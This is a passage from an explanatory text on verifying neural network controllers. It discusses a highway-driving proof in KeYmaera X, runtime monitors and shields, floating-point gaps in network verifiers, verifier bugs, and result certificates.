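The drone in the last section flew on with a critical battery because nobody had written a requirement about it. Even with a complete requirement, a model checker only proves something about a model. The proof applies to the real controller only if every link between the two holds:

| Link | What can go wrong | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
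| Requirement | It is incomplete or mistranslated | The drone with the critical battery |
| Environment model | The surroundings behave in ways that the model leaves out | A driving simulator whose other cars rarely brake hard |
| Translation | The checker receives a different system | Integers became 32-bit numbers, and an unsafe system passed as safe |
| Arithmetic | The controller rounds differently from the verifier | The same input gave different network outputs on different hardware |
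| Solver | The verifier has a bug | Two network verifiers "proved" false statements because of an error in a shared library |
| Running code | Software around the controller changes the effect of its output | A "brake" command that made a simulated car speed up |

The two driving cases come from one study, which also shows how to connect a proof to a neural network.

### A proved model of highway driving

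In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a network that drives a car on a highway and must not hit other cars. They first used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a model containing no network is safe. They wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, which combines program steps with continuous motion.

The model has two cars in one lane, one of which is controlled. The controlled car makes a decision at least every T seconds, while the other car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any moment. The model allows more than one controller, because when the controlled car is behind, it may take any action that leaves enough room to brake later, even if the front car brakes as hard as it can.

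Suppose both cars are 5 meters long, drive at 30 meters per second, and can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s². The controlled car decides once per second. Either car needs 90 meters to stop, so the rule works out as follows:

- Braking is safe if the cars' positions are more than 5 meters apart.
- Idling (keeping the same speed) is safe above 35 meters, because the car may travel 30 meters before it can start to brake.
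- Accelerating is safe above 70 meters. In one second the car travels 32.5 meters and reaches 35 meters per second, from which it needs 122.5 meters to stop. That makes 155 meters in total, 65 more than the front car needs.

The inductive invariant is that the controlled car can still avoid a crash by braking. Every allowed action preserves it until the next decision, so the proof covers trips of any length. It also covers all values of the speed limit, reaction time and braking power, if the trip starts in a state where a crash is avoidable. A similar proof covers a controlled car that drives in front.

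### Guarding the network or verifying it

ModelPlex turns the proved model into a formula that tests whether an action is allowed in the current state. The car can evaluate this formula while driving, so the formula can serve as a runtime monitor. If the network picks a forbidden action, the monitor replaces it with a fallback, in this case braking. A less disruptive version, called a shield, uses the allowed action that the network ranks highest. Both treat the network as a black box, so its size hardly matters.

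The other option is to prove before deployment that the network never picks a forbidden action in any state that satisfies the invariant, so the car can drive without a monitor. This check involves only one copy of the network and one decision, because the proof about the model covers what happens over time. But the formula contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers don't support, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which does.

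### What the simulator left out

The networks supplied with the task didn't fit the written specification. "Brake" lowered a target speed by 5 meters per second, and a second controller adjusted the car's speed toward that target. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. Prebet and colleagues changed this so that each action set the acceleration directly, and trained a new network with two layers of 256 neurons.

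Prebet and colleagues saw no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives. NCubeV then analyzed the network for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network picks a forbidden action. Simulations started from sample states in these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. The simulations produced 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

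The 1,000 drives had missed these crashes partly because the simulator seems to start from only a small part of the possible states. It also moves the other cars with a model originally developed to explain traffic jams, in which cars rarely brake hard. This table shows the effect of an emergency stop in new sets of 1,000 drives, all from states where a crash was avoidable:

| Front car | Controller | Drives with a crash | Average reward |
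|---|---|---|---|
| Usual behavior | Network alone | 0% | 17.63 |
| Usual behavior | With monitor | 0% | 16.72 |
| Usual behavior | With shield | 0% | 17.63 |
| Emergency stop | Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Emergency stop | With monitor | 0% | 16.47 |
| Emergency stop | With shield | 0% | 16.47 |

The shield prevented every crash without reducing performance in normal traffic. The monitor reduced reward slightly, probably because it always brakes when it intervenes, while the shield can idle instead.

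Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where the front car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. The network had no crashes in 1,000 drives with a braking front car. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, this time with up to five cars. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. Neither network was proved safe, so the study's practical successes are the monitor and the shield.

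In 221 of these simulations, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. The cause was the simulator's arithmetic, which moves cars in small jumps instead of continuously. If each jump lasts a tenth of a second and uses the speed at its start, a car braking from 30 meters per second stops after 91.5 meters instead of 90. A front car braking from 10 meters per second goes only half a meter too far, so the simulated gap shrinks by one meter too much. With smaller jumps, these crashes disappeared.

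The model also has gaps, since it covers only a single lane and does not include sensor errors. Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the written specification supported the model, but they point out that other projects may have no such document.

A monitor can also detect differences between the model and the world. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, recommends checking the environment's behavior at runtime as well as the controller's. On the highway, this could reveal a front car braking harder than the model allows. A warning doesn't restore the guarantee, and the check is useful only if the model fits the environment most of the time. In the highway study, a full environment check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues instead checked only whether the state satisfied the invariant,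 and they widened the speed limits because the simulator sometimes exceeded the official ones. The shield had no crashes in these tests, but the proof doesn't guarantee that result because the simulator violates its assumptions.

### Exact and rounded arithmetic

Most network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than single precision keeps and rounds back to 2²⁴.

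The order in which numbers are added can also change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If this sum is one action's score and the policy compares it with another action's score of 0.6, the order can determine which action the policy takes. The order depends on the graphics processor and software library, and it can change with the number of inputs processed at once.

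In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tested eight verifiers on networks they had designed to be sensitive to such details. One network classified 98% of images correctly in one precision and 0.1% in the other. Every verifier missed behavior that could occur when the networks ran. Ordinary networks are unlikely to change this much, but the test shows that a proof assuming exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee how a network behaves when it runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented inputs that violated the guarantees of two verifiers.

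The safest solution is to check the network in the arithmetic it will run in, with the same precision, rounding and order of operations. If the order can vary, the verifier must cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is computationally intractable in general. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, is easier to verify because sums are the same in any order unless they overflow. Btor2 can express it exactly, so rounding a network for Btor2 is a drawback only if the deployed controller uses different arithmetic.

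These differences also affect how people score verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some violating inputs no longer violated the requirement when replayed on other hardware. They published two sets of results, one strict and one with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more violations counted and contradicted more proofs, so one tool's credited proofs fell from 1,122 to 740.

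### Errors in the verifiers

In this competition, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it, but a tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply the proof. A wrong proof is detected only if another tool finds a violation, which may not happen on hard problems.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on problems with known answers, using 26 small networks trained to contain 206 violations that standard search methods miss. Two verifiers, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues used to train controllers, reported proofs of some requirements that the networks violate. Both relied on the same library, which handled one type of averaging layer incorrectly, so comparing their results would not have exposed the error. The library's developers have fixed it. A 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, also gave false proofs,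 but Zhou and colleagues could not establish why.

No verifier gave a false proof on the plain fully connected networks, the most common type in the control benchmarks. This is encouraging for controllers, although a test on a few dozen hidden violations can't show that a verifier has no bugs.

### Checking a result with a second tool

Without certificates, a person has to settle disagreements between solvers. When solvers disagreed in the 2025 CHC-COMP, a competition for solvers that reason about logical rules, a volunteer had to work out the correct answers.

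*Btor2-Cert* (Ádám, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) checks the results that software verifiers give for hardware designs. It translates a Btor2 circuit into C, runs a software verifier, and translates the verifier's witness, a certificate for its result, back into Btor2. A validator then checks the witness against the original circuit, so a mistake in the translation to C can't cause a false proof to be accepted.

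In their example circuit, a starts at 2 and halves at every step, rounding down. The variable b starts at 0 and flips its lowest bit at every step, so it alternates between 0 and 1. The bad state has a = 0, b = 2 and an input of 42. The validator can test a proposed invariant at several levels:

| Proposed invariant | Result |
|---|---|
| "True" (all states) | Always holds, but doesn't exclude the bad state |
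| b ≠ 2 | Always holds and excludes the bad state, but isn't inductive, because 3 is followed by 2 |
| b ≤ 1 | Passes every check |

If b can start at any value, the circuit is unsafe. If b starts at 2, it goes through 2, 3, 2 while a goes through 2, 1, 0, so an input of 42 in the third state triggers the violation. The validator confirms this by simulating the run.

On 1,214 circuits, the strictest check confirmed 329 of 576 translated proofs, and simulation confirmed 578 of 899 violations. A verdict can be right even if its witness is rejected. One verifier, CBMC, accounted for 310 of the 321 rejected violations because its witness files often described impossible runs. Its screen output usually contained a correct run, and using that instead raised its confirmed violations from 59 to 359 of 369. The validator also confirmed 37 violations that CBMC had found and the bounded model checker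 in ABC had missed.

Certificates need not put developers off. After the hardware competition made them mandatory for bit-level safety in 2024, the number of entrants rose from three to nine. According to Froleyks and colleagues, entrants found that writing a correct model checker took much more work than adding certificates. The HWMCC (2025) rules still required proofs only in the bit-level safety track. For liveness and word-level designs, tools had to supply violating runs but not proofs.

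### Certificates for neural controllers

Anyone can recheck a neural ranking function or barrier certificate with a different solver. A stronger check would validate each step of a proof produced by the first solver. SAT competitions have required such proofs for almost a decade, but Froleyks and colleagues note that the SMT competition has no universal standard for them.

Checks of neural policies are less developed. Some network verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues point out that these methods are tied to a specific verifier. For policy predicate abstraction, the groups of states that the policy can reach would be a natural certificate, since together they form an inductive invariant. However, checking this certificate would require solving queries about the whole network again.

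A runtime monitor avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on any verdict about the network, but the monitor's own code has to be correct. The VeriPhy tool can generate such code together with a proof that covers the machine's arithmetic. The highway experiments used a Python version of the monitor, which has no such proof.
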